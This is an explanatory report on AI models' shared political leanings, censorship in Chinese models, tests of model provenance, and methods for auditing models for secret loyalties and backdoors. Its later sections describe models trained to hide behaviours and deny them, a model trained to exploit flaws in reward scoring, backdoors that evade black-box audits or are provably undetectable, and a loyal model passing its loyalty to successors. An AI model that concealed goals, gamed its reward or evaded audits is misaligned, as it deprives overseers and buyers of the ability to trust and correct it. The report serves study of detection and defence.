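| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Tone score | Helpfulness score | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
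| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 38.0% | 76.3% | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 33.2% | 78.8% | – |
| Claude Opus (4.8 in the first column, 4.7 in the rest) | 43% | 39.3% | 64.3% | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 25.2% | 71.5% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 40.5% | 72.8% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | – | 31.1% | 82.9% | – |

The average of the tone and helpfulness scores is between 56.0% and 57.2% for GPT-5.5, Gemini, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral's model. These similar averages don't establish a common lean across the three countries, because neither score shows which side a model favoured. Two models with opposite slants could get the same tone score, and the helpfulness score is an average over all replies. The evidence of a shared lean comes from the other two columns, which don't cover Mistral.

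Grok was closest to the middle in its policy choices but had the least consistent tone, which shows how much the choice of measure matters. An earlier version, Grok 4.1 Fast, had the most consistent tone of any commercial model, at 47.4%, so a buyer can't rely on a brand's score from last year. Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's paired requests on Grok 4.3 and got 53%, far below the 96% that Anthropic reported for Grok 4. The two tests used different versions and graders, and Anthropic had included Grok's system prompt, so we can't tell how much the model itself had changed.

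### Subjects that Beijing censors

Chinese models differ much more clearly on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asks models about sensitive subjects and measures what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points they agree with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

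An earlier evaluation, using 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The trade publication iHLS reports that DeepSeek followed the Party's line in English as well as Chinese. So even two Chinese developers can expose foreign users to different amounts of censorship.

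NIST is not a neutral evaluator of Chinese models. In its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the American commerce secretary presents the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But academic research has also found political bias in Chinese models. CEIAS, a think tank, summarises research in which Chinese models gave shorter answers to sensitive questions, disputed their premises, left out important facts or made up false ones. Another study found Communist Party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism.

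These comparisons involve few models, which limits how much they can prove about national origin. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares refusals by four Chinese and four American models. There are only 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, so a random division would produce even the most extreme possible difference one time in 70.

This censorship doesn't always pass to models that other companies make from Chinese ones. CTGT, an American AI company, trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's model acknowledged them. CTGT tested only these two models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over.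 Someone who fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights directly would have less reason to expect the censorship to disappear.

### Why the leanings are alike

*The Hidden Bias* attributes the models' shared left lean to shared training text, because models with different designs vary so little in their politics. That similarity alone can't establish the cause, since similar guidelines could also produce it. There is better evidence that widely copied text can shift a model's politics. Waight, Yang and colleagues showed this for Chinese state media in a Nature study, described by Clark and Kiderra in *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*.

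Waight and colleagues searched a large public collection of web text and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that shared substantial wording with state-coordinated media. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese text, and up to 23% of the documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Only about 12% came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the documents. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on 6,400 news articles scripted by the Chinese state. Fortune (2026) reports that the model's answers became more favourable to Beijing in nearly 80% of comparisons. After 64,000 articles, it described China as democratic.

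Commercial models show a pattern that fits this explanation. When the researchers asked models the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, human raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On other subjects, the rate was no different from chance. Across 37 countries, models also portrayed governments that had more control over the media more favourably in the national language than in English, though this is only a correlation. Holders who work in the same language may therefore share a slant even if they buy from rival companies and nobody at those companies intended it.

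Later training seems to matter as well. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Potter and others in which 18 models preferred Biden to Trump, and the preference was stronger after developers trained them to follow instructions and please human raters. They also cite Fulay and others, who found that training models to be truthful made them lean further left. The training examples may have been slanted, or the accurate answers to some questions may favor one side.

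Models might also pick up a political lean from training on one another's outputs. The Decoder offers this as a possible reason why Grok often gives left-leaning answers. This is plausible, because a model readily learns opinions stated openly in the outputs it is trained on, but it remains a guess. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Marketing a model to conservatives evidently doesn't remove a lean that came from its training text, raters or parent model.

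A developer can change a model's political lean. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for balanced and helpful replies. Its tone score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score on Anthropic's paired requests rose from 82% to 98%. The second result is better evidence because the researchers used much the same list of techniques to train the model as to grade its tone. The model's policy choices moved from −8.1 to −5.0. Common web text may explain models' initial lean, but if the lean persists, it is partly because developers haven't tried hard enough to change it or don't want to.

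### Governments that want a different default

China requires developers to steer their models in a particular political direction. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that Pan and Xu compared nine Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. They attributed the difference between the Chinese and foreign models' responses to China's 2023 rules for generative AI (the Interim Measures) and to later enforcement campaigns. A shared legal duty is a better explanation than a shared base model for why competing Chinese companies' models avoid the same subjects.

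The United States has so far relied on federal purchasing rules to address political bias in AI. President Trump's July 2025 order covers the AI that federal agencies buy and, according to Világgazdaság, calls for it to be neutral and nonpartisan. Democrats fear that the order will push models to the right. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects that the administration has not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship.

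The missing definition gives officials wide discretion. Gemini would win a contract judged by the Washington Post's method, and Grok would win one judged by how centrist its policy choices are but lose one judged by tone. An administration could choose the test that suits a favoured supplier, or make every supplier guess what would please it.

The order may already affect what companies publish. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic promoted its even-handedness test as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Companies also have a commercial reason to seem neutral, since people in Hall's study trusted neutral answers more and were more willing to use the models that gave them. Yet nearly a year after the order, most chatbots in the Washington Post's test still leaned left. The Post's test doesn't directly measure the order's effect, because a company can sell agencies a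 version with different instructions from its public chatbot.

### How a shared lean affects diffused control

A shared political lean can influence many people at once. In a study of 935 voters by Potter and others, which Phan and colleagues cite, short conversations with a model reduced stated support for Trump among roughly a fifth of his supporters. In The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, University of Washington researcher Jillian Fisher says that people became more likely to mirror a model's bias after a few interactions, regardless of their original party. Neither finding shows that the effect lasts until an election. But if most assistants lean the same way, using several of them won't cancel out that influence.

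Shared refusals could be more serious, because a person gets no help at all if every assistant refuses. This seems rare for American political requests. When Phan and colleagues tested five models on Anthropic's requests, GPT-5.5 refused 1%, Claude Opus 4.7 3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% and Grok 4.3 10%. All five could have refused at most 1% of the requests, because GPT-5.5 refused no more than that. This limit doesn't apply to more dangerous requests, or to people in China who can use only models that follow the same censorship rules.

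Holders of a model can act on an open political lean, but they can't act on a hidden loyalty until somebody finds it. Newspapers and universities have measured open leans, so a ministry can find out about a model's lean before buying it. Holders can also switch to a more balanced model, train their own copy of an open-weight model, or change the model's instructions. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values.

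However, instructions don't always work well. Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7. Its tone score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4% because it became more reluctant to argue for either side. Most people will probably never change the instructions, so a few companies control the default. Hall suggests that companies could offer models with different political views, so that no company dictates its values to everyone, but he worries that people would choose models that only tell them what they already believe.

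A lean that nobody planned also doesn't give anyone control over other people's systems. It can help a political party win an argument, but the party's leaders can't use it to make the models leak a rival's plans or obey an unlawful order. The companies that set the models' default leanings have more power than the party, because they can change them. Grok gave only right-leaning answers on transgender rights, matching Musk's public position, and The Decoder took this as a sign that somebody had steered the model on that subject.

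A known political lean, like accidental favouritism, could make a hidden loyalty harder to detect, because evaluators may attribute special treatment of one left-wing candidate to the lean. They could check by comparing the model's answers about that candidate with its answers about rivals in the same party, since a general lean to the left would be much less likely to cause a difference between them.

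## Can a model's origin be established?

Two models that give the same slanted answer may descend from one base model, or their developers may have trained them on similar text. A ministry that buys from two suppliers to spread its risk needs to know which. It can rely on the developers' records, or someone can compare the models for signs of common descent.

### Keeping a record

A model's provenance is the record of where its weights, data and code came from and who changed them.

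| Part of the record | What it should contain | What a holder could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version of any parent model | Whether a flaw reported in another model may affect this one |
| Data | Sources, suppliers, and any models whose outputs were used | Whether a known batch of poisoned text got in |
| Code | Training software and libraries, with version numbers | Whether the developer used a corrupted library |
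| People | Who could alter the data or weights, and who approved each release | Who could have planted something |
| Later changes | Each round of fine-tuning, merging or compression | Whether this is still the model that somebody tested |

A digital signature lets users check that a model file is the one its developer signed. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check a downloaded copy. A hospital can use this to detect changes made after signing, but not to tell whether the file was already compromised when the developer signed it. Crypto AG, for example, could have validly signed every rigged machine it sold. The signature also doesn't cover fine-tuned versions, so a hospital that fine-tunes the model would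 have to sign its own version and record the fingerprint of the original.

In software, a bill of materials is a list of everything that went into a product. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. When hackers corrupted the LiteLLM library in March 2026, a company with such a list could have looked up whether it used the affected versions. But the list may be wrong or incomplete if its author doesn't know what went into the product or lies about it.

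Hugging Face is the closest thing to a public registry of open models. Publishers can tag a model's parent and describe the model in a document called a model card. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models had a card, and that half of the cards were no longer than about 240 words, which leaves little room for a training history.

### Comparing weights

A developer who secretly copies a model won't record it, so investigators need tests that don't depend on the developer's word.

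The layers of a neural network contain thousands of hidden units, whose order makes no difference to what the network computes. Training starts from random numbers, so the seventeenth unit in one model resembles the seventeenth unit in a separately trained model only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use these facts in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to test whether two models were trained independently. They shuffle one model's units many times and check whether the original order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. If the models are unrelated, the original order is equivalent to another random shuffle, and the chance that it beats 999 others is one in a thousand. This holds even if both models trained on the same text.

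Among 21 models with Llama 2's architecture, the researchers correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, derives from Llama 2 but had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. A buyer who chose both for variety would have had two models with the same base.

The one-in-a-thousand calculation does not hold if someone deliberately disguises a copy. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first works out which units in the two models correspond. It works across different architectures, and it still recognised copies in which they had retrained whole layers. However, its error rate is based on trials with 141 unrelated pairs, not on a proof. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how models route information internally as they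 process up to 60 test prompts. Derivatives scored above 0.98 for similarity, and unrelated families scored below 0.22.

Most of these tests can't tell which of two related models came first. That matters because a backdoor planted in a derivative doesn't threaten its parent. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solve this by adding a third model from the same family. Picture the parent at one corner of a triangle and two fine-tuned models at the others. If fine-tuning moved both models equally far in unrelated directions, the angle at the parent is 90 degrees and the angles at the children are 45. The cosine is therefore 0 at the parent and 0.71 at each child, and the model with the lower cosine is probably the parent. More generally, if $\rho$ is the cosine at the parent and one child moved $\lambda$ times as far as the other, that child has the higher cosine whenever

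$$\rho<\frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

A barely altered copy has a small $\lambda$, so it is harder to distinguish from its parent when the third model has changed a lot. The method got 95.3% of parent–child decisions right on 176 language models from 16 families.

But Li and colleagues used publishers' declarations on Hugging Face as the correct answers, so their result applies to relations that nobody was hiding. A developer with something to hide might also disguise the weights.

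Distillation is a bigger gap. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher because it started from its own weights. Their test should detect that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started from Qwen's weights, which is the relation that matters most for subliminal learning. It should not detect the distillation from R1, and distillation is how R1's insecure coding reached a Llama model.

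### Comparing answers

Outsiders can't examine a closed model's weights, but they can compare its answers with those of possible ancestors. Li and colleagues ran an earlier test of this kind on their own collection of models. It found 91.25% of the related pairs, and 99.32% of the pairs it flagged were related. The collection had 160 related pairs and 2,400 unrelated ones, so the test found 146 related pairs, missed 14 and raised one false alarm.

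The risk of a false accusation grows with the number of models tested. If a test wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models and an investigator tries it on 50 of them, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, deal with this by examining all the candidates together.

In one method, researchers give the target model and every candidate ancestor the same 100,000 unfinished sentences and measure how much each candidate's continuations differ from the target's. To test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, they shuffle the difference scores among the candidates, sentence by sentence, a thousand times. Shuffling removes any consistent difference between candidates, so the results show how close the nearest one would come by chance. If chance would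 produce a candidate that close no more than 5% of the time, they add it to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the procedure with the rest until no remaining candidate passes the test.

Let $A$ be the set of true ancestors among the candidates and $S$ the final list. With enough sentences, the method is meant to guarantee that

$$\Pr(A\subseteq S)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate the investigator has chosen. At $\alpha=0.05$, the list should include every true ancestor in at least 95% of investigations. This doesn't mean that a model on the list is 95% likely to be an ancestor. An investigator could meet the guarantee by listing every candidate, so the length of the list matters too.

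Qiu and colleagues collected 455 popular models from Hugging Face, all with declared family links and at most 3 billion parameters. Each trial mixed a model's true ancestors with randomly chosen unrelated models, in pools of 5 to 100. There were 383 test cases with one ancestor and 118 with two, but too few with three to use. With two ancestors among 50 candidates, the list of identified ancestors included both true ones 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average, so an unrelated model appeared roughly once or twice in every ten investigations.

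The guarantee covers only ancestors that are in the pool. If the real parent is an unreleased model, the method can't identify it, so an empty list doesn't prove that a model has no parent. Qiu and colleagues propose using the probability from the first round as a "non-infringement score", but a high score means only that the test found no link to these candidates. The guarantee also holds only if true ancestors resemble the target more than the other candidates do, which may not be true after heavy retraining. Finally, the calculation treats unrelated candidates as equally distant from the target. Goel and colleagues found that accurate models resemble each other more than weak ones do, so a strong but unrelated model might look like an ancestor.

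*Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only text from the suspect model, but the investigator must also see the probabilities that the possible ancestor assigns to each next token. A ministry comparing two closed products usually could not see these probabilities for either one. The test also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it.

### The Solar Open dispute

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that another Korean company, Upstage, had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, made by China's Zhipu AI. The accusation was serious because Upstage was competing in a government programme that required companies to train their models from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko found a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which keep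 the numbers passing between layers within a steady range.

The measure was the cosine between two lists of weights. For most weights in unrelated models, positive and negative entries cancel out and the cosine is near zero, so 0.968 looks like strong evidence of copying. But LayerNorm weights are scaling factors, which normally start at one and stay positive, so any two lists of them point in much the same direction. If two otherwise unrelated lists both have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their cosine is about

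$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

This equals 0.968 when $\sigma$ is 18% of $\mu$. A similarity as high as Ko's could therefore arise without copying. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them removes the effect and gives the Pearson correlation. KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage calculated this correlation and found no overlapping learning patterns.

Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, answered Ko on 2 January at a livestreamed meeting with about 70 people from industry and government. He showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The error in the logs started high and fell gradually, as expected when training starts from random weights. A copy of GLM would have predicted text well from the start.

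Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. According to Digital Today, he said that the disputed weights were about 0.0004% of the model and that this showed the other 99.9996% to be completely different. KoreaTechDesk reports instead that 0.0004% of the parameters matched. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) supports the first version. It describes a model with 48 layers and 4,096 numbers passing between them. Two LayerNorm lists per layer would make 393,216 weights out of 102.6 billion, or about 0.0004%. The figure is only the disputed part's share of the model, so it can't show that the rest is different.

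Kim also said that the two models' tokenizers shared only about 80,000 entries, or 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary, whereas related tokenizers usually share over 70%. The overlap is 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary, still below the 70% he cited.

Upstage acknowledges in its technical report that it kept part of its model's architecture close to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Zhipu's GLM-4.5. Borrowing a design doesn't carry over anything the original model learned, so it wouldn't pass on a backdoor.

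Ko apologised within two days of making the claim. VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* quotes him accepting that similar layer values alone can't easily establish that models share weights. On 15 January the science ministry said it had checked the technical reports and found that Upstage had designed its model and trained the weights itself. In a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry said complaints about how Upstage had credited its references were an ethical matter, not a technical one.

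So Ko's evidence failed, and the ministry accepted Upstage's account. Upstage had produced both the logs and the technical report, but outsiders can check its account by downloading both models and comparing the much larger sets of weights that Ko left out. The ministry did disqualify another entrant, Naver Cloud, for using an existing open model's weights to process video and audio. Its evidence was a technical report in which Naver openly disclosed this.

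Even a model trained from scratch can be heavily influenced by other models. Upstage trained Solar Open on 20 trillion tokens, including 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text made with the help of machine-learning models. The dispute was about whether weights had been copied, so settling it did not establish what Solar Open might have learned from those models.

### What developers have to disclose

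The Korean programme set an unusually strict standard. According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry judges originality by whether a model started from random weights and whether its training is fully traceable. The standard applies to companies that want the programme's support, not to everyone who sells a model in Korea.

General laws require less. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they used synthetic data, but not to name a base model. China requires public applications built on a registered model to display that model's name and filing number, so users can see which model an application runs on, but not what that model was made from.

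The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose which other models theirs came from. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content, and those with older models have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers are asked to list any existing model that the new one modifies and any models on the market that generated synthetic data for it. If developers answer honestly, the synthetic data entry would reveal distillation, which weight tests miss.

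The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation for regulators and to inform companies that build on their models, but it exempts most open-source models from both duties. The rules for model developers mostly don't apply to companies that fine-tune someone else's model, because under the Commission's guidelines a company normally counts as the developer of a new model only if its training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A hospital that fine-tunes Qwen on its discharge letters would use far less than that, as would the publishers of most derivatives on Hugging Face.

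## Can a buyer verify whom a model serves?

A model's family tree shows who could have planted a loyalty in it, but not whether anyone did. Finding that out requires examining the model itself, and what an auditor can learn depends on how much access the developer gives. A *black-box* audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a *white-box* audit also uses its internals. A few developers go further and publish the data and process that produced the model.

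### Asking the model

Most buyers of closed models see only the models' answers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside auditors of unreleased models generally get no more than that. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that audits limited to answers rarely detected a model's secret loyalty, even when the auditor knew whom the model favored, though inspecting the training data did reveal the tampering.

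Auditors did better in a test that covered a wider range of hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One of the behaviours was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

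These figures make the auditor look more reliable than it is. An agent that succeeded could have made nine false accusations as well. Every model had a secret, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly suspect a model without one. The average success rate across all the tools also fell to 22.2% on the models that the researchers had trained most effectively to hide their secrets. The best tool works only if the auditor can have the model continue raw text, which many chat services don't allow.

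### Looking inside

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of whether more access helps, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring systems that developers use in training, then asked four teams that did not know about this aim to look for anything worrying. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four teams found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

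Since the successful teams had both weights and data, the game doesn't show how much the weights alone helped. Later comparisons suggest that weights help less than one might hope. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One gave advice that suited a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. White-box methods consistently helped an auditor guess the secret, but the best black-box methods, such as making the model finish a sentence the auditor had begun, helped more. The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for, whereas a ministry worried about a hidden loyalty would not.

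In AuditBench, white-box tools raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by three or four percentage points. The agent often failed to use good evidence. One tool, meant to make models more honest, made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these.

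A model's internals contain evidence of a backdoor in at least some cases. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, which people can try to label. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with a harmless backdoor that switched them from English to French or German. The features separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the trigger, and an auditor's main problem is finding it.

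Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the need to know it by comparing the suspect with a second model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune this reference on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. They then score a new prompt $x$ by how far apart the two models are:

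$$s(x)=\sum_l \lVert h_l^{R}(x)-h_l^{S}(x)\rVert,$$

where $h_l^{S}(x)$ and $h_l^{R}(x)$ are the activity of the suspect and the reference at layer $l$. A high score tells the auditor which subjects to investigate.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activity, prompts with that trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. For a backdoor that required two conditions at once, prompts that met both scored only 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that only partly met the conditions scored nearly 4. In these tests, an attacker who knew about the method could not evade it without weakening the backdoor.

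The method's results depend on the choice of reference model. A ministry that checked a Qwen derivative against the original Qwen model could find something the derivative's maker had added. It would probably miss any loyalty Alibaba had planted in the original, because both models would have it. To check for that, the ministry should use a reference from a different model family, which the method allows.

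### Scanners and false alarms

A hospital that downloads a model wants something closer to a virus scanner. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Microsoft researchers built for open-weight models. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to repeat some of this text, then tests which fragments have an unusual effect on the model's attention and output. Running the scanner doesn't require knowing the trigger or what the backdoor does.

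Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, claims to find part of a trigger phrase without running the model. The test worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In eight models built to resist the test, the trigger still stood out in some parts of the weights but no longer came first in the overall ranking. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flagged all three backdoored models in an early trial, but it also marked all five clean models as suspicious. The figures below for Microsoft's scanner come from AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

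| Test | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 found | 0 of 13 flagged |
| Khilar, ordinary backdoors | part of the trigger found in 14 of 14 | – |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 found | 5 of 5 called suspicious |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still check 13 without a false alarm about 5% of the time. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare. Suppose one open model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 backdoored ones and 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real.

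Nobody knows what proportion of released models contain a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model. Banerjee and Aarne count Pliny the Liberator's alteration of DeepSeek's R1 as a successful backdoor, so the two works either draw on different cases or apply different standards of proof.

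False alarms are hard to avoid because clean models have many behaviours that resemble backdoors. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:", which abruptly but harmlessly changes the model's language. The essay concludes that one can't defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. That is too strong for simple backdoors, since these scanners have found dozens without that information, but it's more persuasive for a loyalty with no trigger phrase or fixed action. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

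### Reading the training data

An open-weight release contains only the finished model. A *fully open* release also includes the code, checkpoints from different stages of training, and the training data or the means to rebuild it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models this way, and EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus this way in 2025.

With a fully open model, an auditor can search the training text for every passage about a suspected beneficiary. If investigators find poisoned documents elsewhere, anyone can check whether the model was trained on them. If the finished model favours somebody, an auditor can test earlier checkpoints to see when this began and then look at the training data from that period. Such a model is also a good candidate for the clean reference that Haselhorst and colleagues need.

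Published data is useful only if the model was actually trained on it. An auditor can test this one segment of training at a time, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the developer's. If an intruder had interfered with 10 of 1,000 segments, an auditor who repeated 100 chosen at random would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. Repeating 300 would raise the chance to about 97%.

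The biggest obstacle to inspecting training data is the amount of text. Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take one person roughly 85,000 years to read without a break. AI systems can read it faster, but they make mistakes. If a monitor wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000, a collection of ten billion documents would produce a million false alarms. The 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would be lost among them. The inspection that caught the hidden loyalty was easier because at least 3% of the examples were poisoned. Subliminal learning also shows that some traits can pass through data that contains nothing suspicious.

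No leading model is open to this degree, so a buyer who insists on it has to accept a less capable system. A closed developer could instead keep auditable records of its training data, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, and let an auditor inspect them in private.

### Backdoors that no audit can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to detect, under assumptions that cryptographers widely accept. They imagine a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, for example by approving or refusing loan applications.

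Their first theorem concerns black-box audits and applies to any classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can deliver a version with a backdoor that no efficient auditor can find by querying it. Even an auditor who can query the version without the backdoor will not find an input on which the two differ, because finding one would be as hard as forging a signature.

The second theorem gives the auditor the complete weights and the training data. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. For every efficient test $D$ that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor,

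$$\bigl|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\bigr|\le \text{negl}(n),$$

where $n$ measures the size of the problem and $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. In other words, every practical test suspects the honest model almost exactly as often as the backdoored one.

This second result is much narrower, covering only two simple types of model whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. For one type, the proof assumes that a problem about lattices (high-dimensional grids of points) is hard to solve, and for the other, that finding a hidden direction in noisy data is hard. Nobody has proved the same for a large language model with ordinary training. The theorems also show only that some backdoors are undetectable, not that all are. These backdoors change a classifier's output, which is far simpler than a loyalty that affects a model's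 behavior across many tasks.

The dishonest company in the second theorem uses the real data and the standard training method, and cheats only in how it picks the random numbers. Publishing the data and code would therefore not expose it. Requiring someone else to supply the random numbers would stop this particular attack.

A customer may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) prove this for certain problems in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer $f(x)$ is a linear function of the input, so that

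$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

for any $r$. A customer who wants the answer for $x$ picks $r$ at random, asks the model about $x+r$ and about $r$, and subtracts. In a suitable number system, each question by itself is completely random. The model never receives $x$, so a trigger hidden in $x$ has no effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the subtraction is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over three independent attempts is wrong about 0.1% of the time.

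This works because the customer knows something about the mathematical form of the correct answers. Nobody knows how to split a request for legal advice into random requests whose answers combine into the advice. A ministry could have another model reword each request, which might remove a trigger phrase, but there is no guarantee that it would. Rewording also wouldn't stop a loyalty that responds to the subject of the request.

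### Thompson's compiler and a second training run

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that computers run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why reading source code proves little if someone has tampered with the compiler. He described a compiler that makes the login program accept a secret password. When it translates a new version of the compiler, it also inserts the code that does this, along with the code that copies both into later versions. The programmer who built it can then delete all of that code from the source. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but each new compiler will still add the secret password to the login program.

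A secretly loyal model that helps train its successors could pass its loyalty on to them, as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor, even if the developer's training plan contained nothing malicious.

David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes a way to detect such a compiler. The investigator first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the source code says, though its machine code will differ because another compiler produced it. The investigator then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the second result should match it bit for bit. The unrelated compiler may have faults of its own, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick.

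An AI model's equivalent of source code is the set of inputs to training: the data, software, settings and random numbers. The equivalent of a compiler is everything that turns those inputs into weights, including the chips and any AI systems that helped. If a second team with different equipment used the same inputs and got exactly the same weights, nobody could have tampered with the first run except by changing the inputs.

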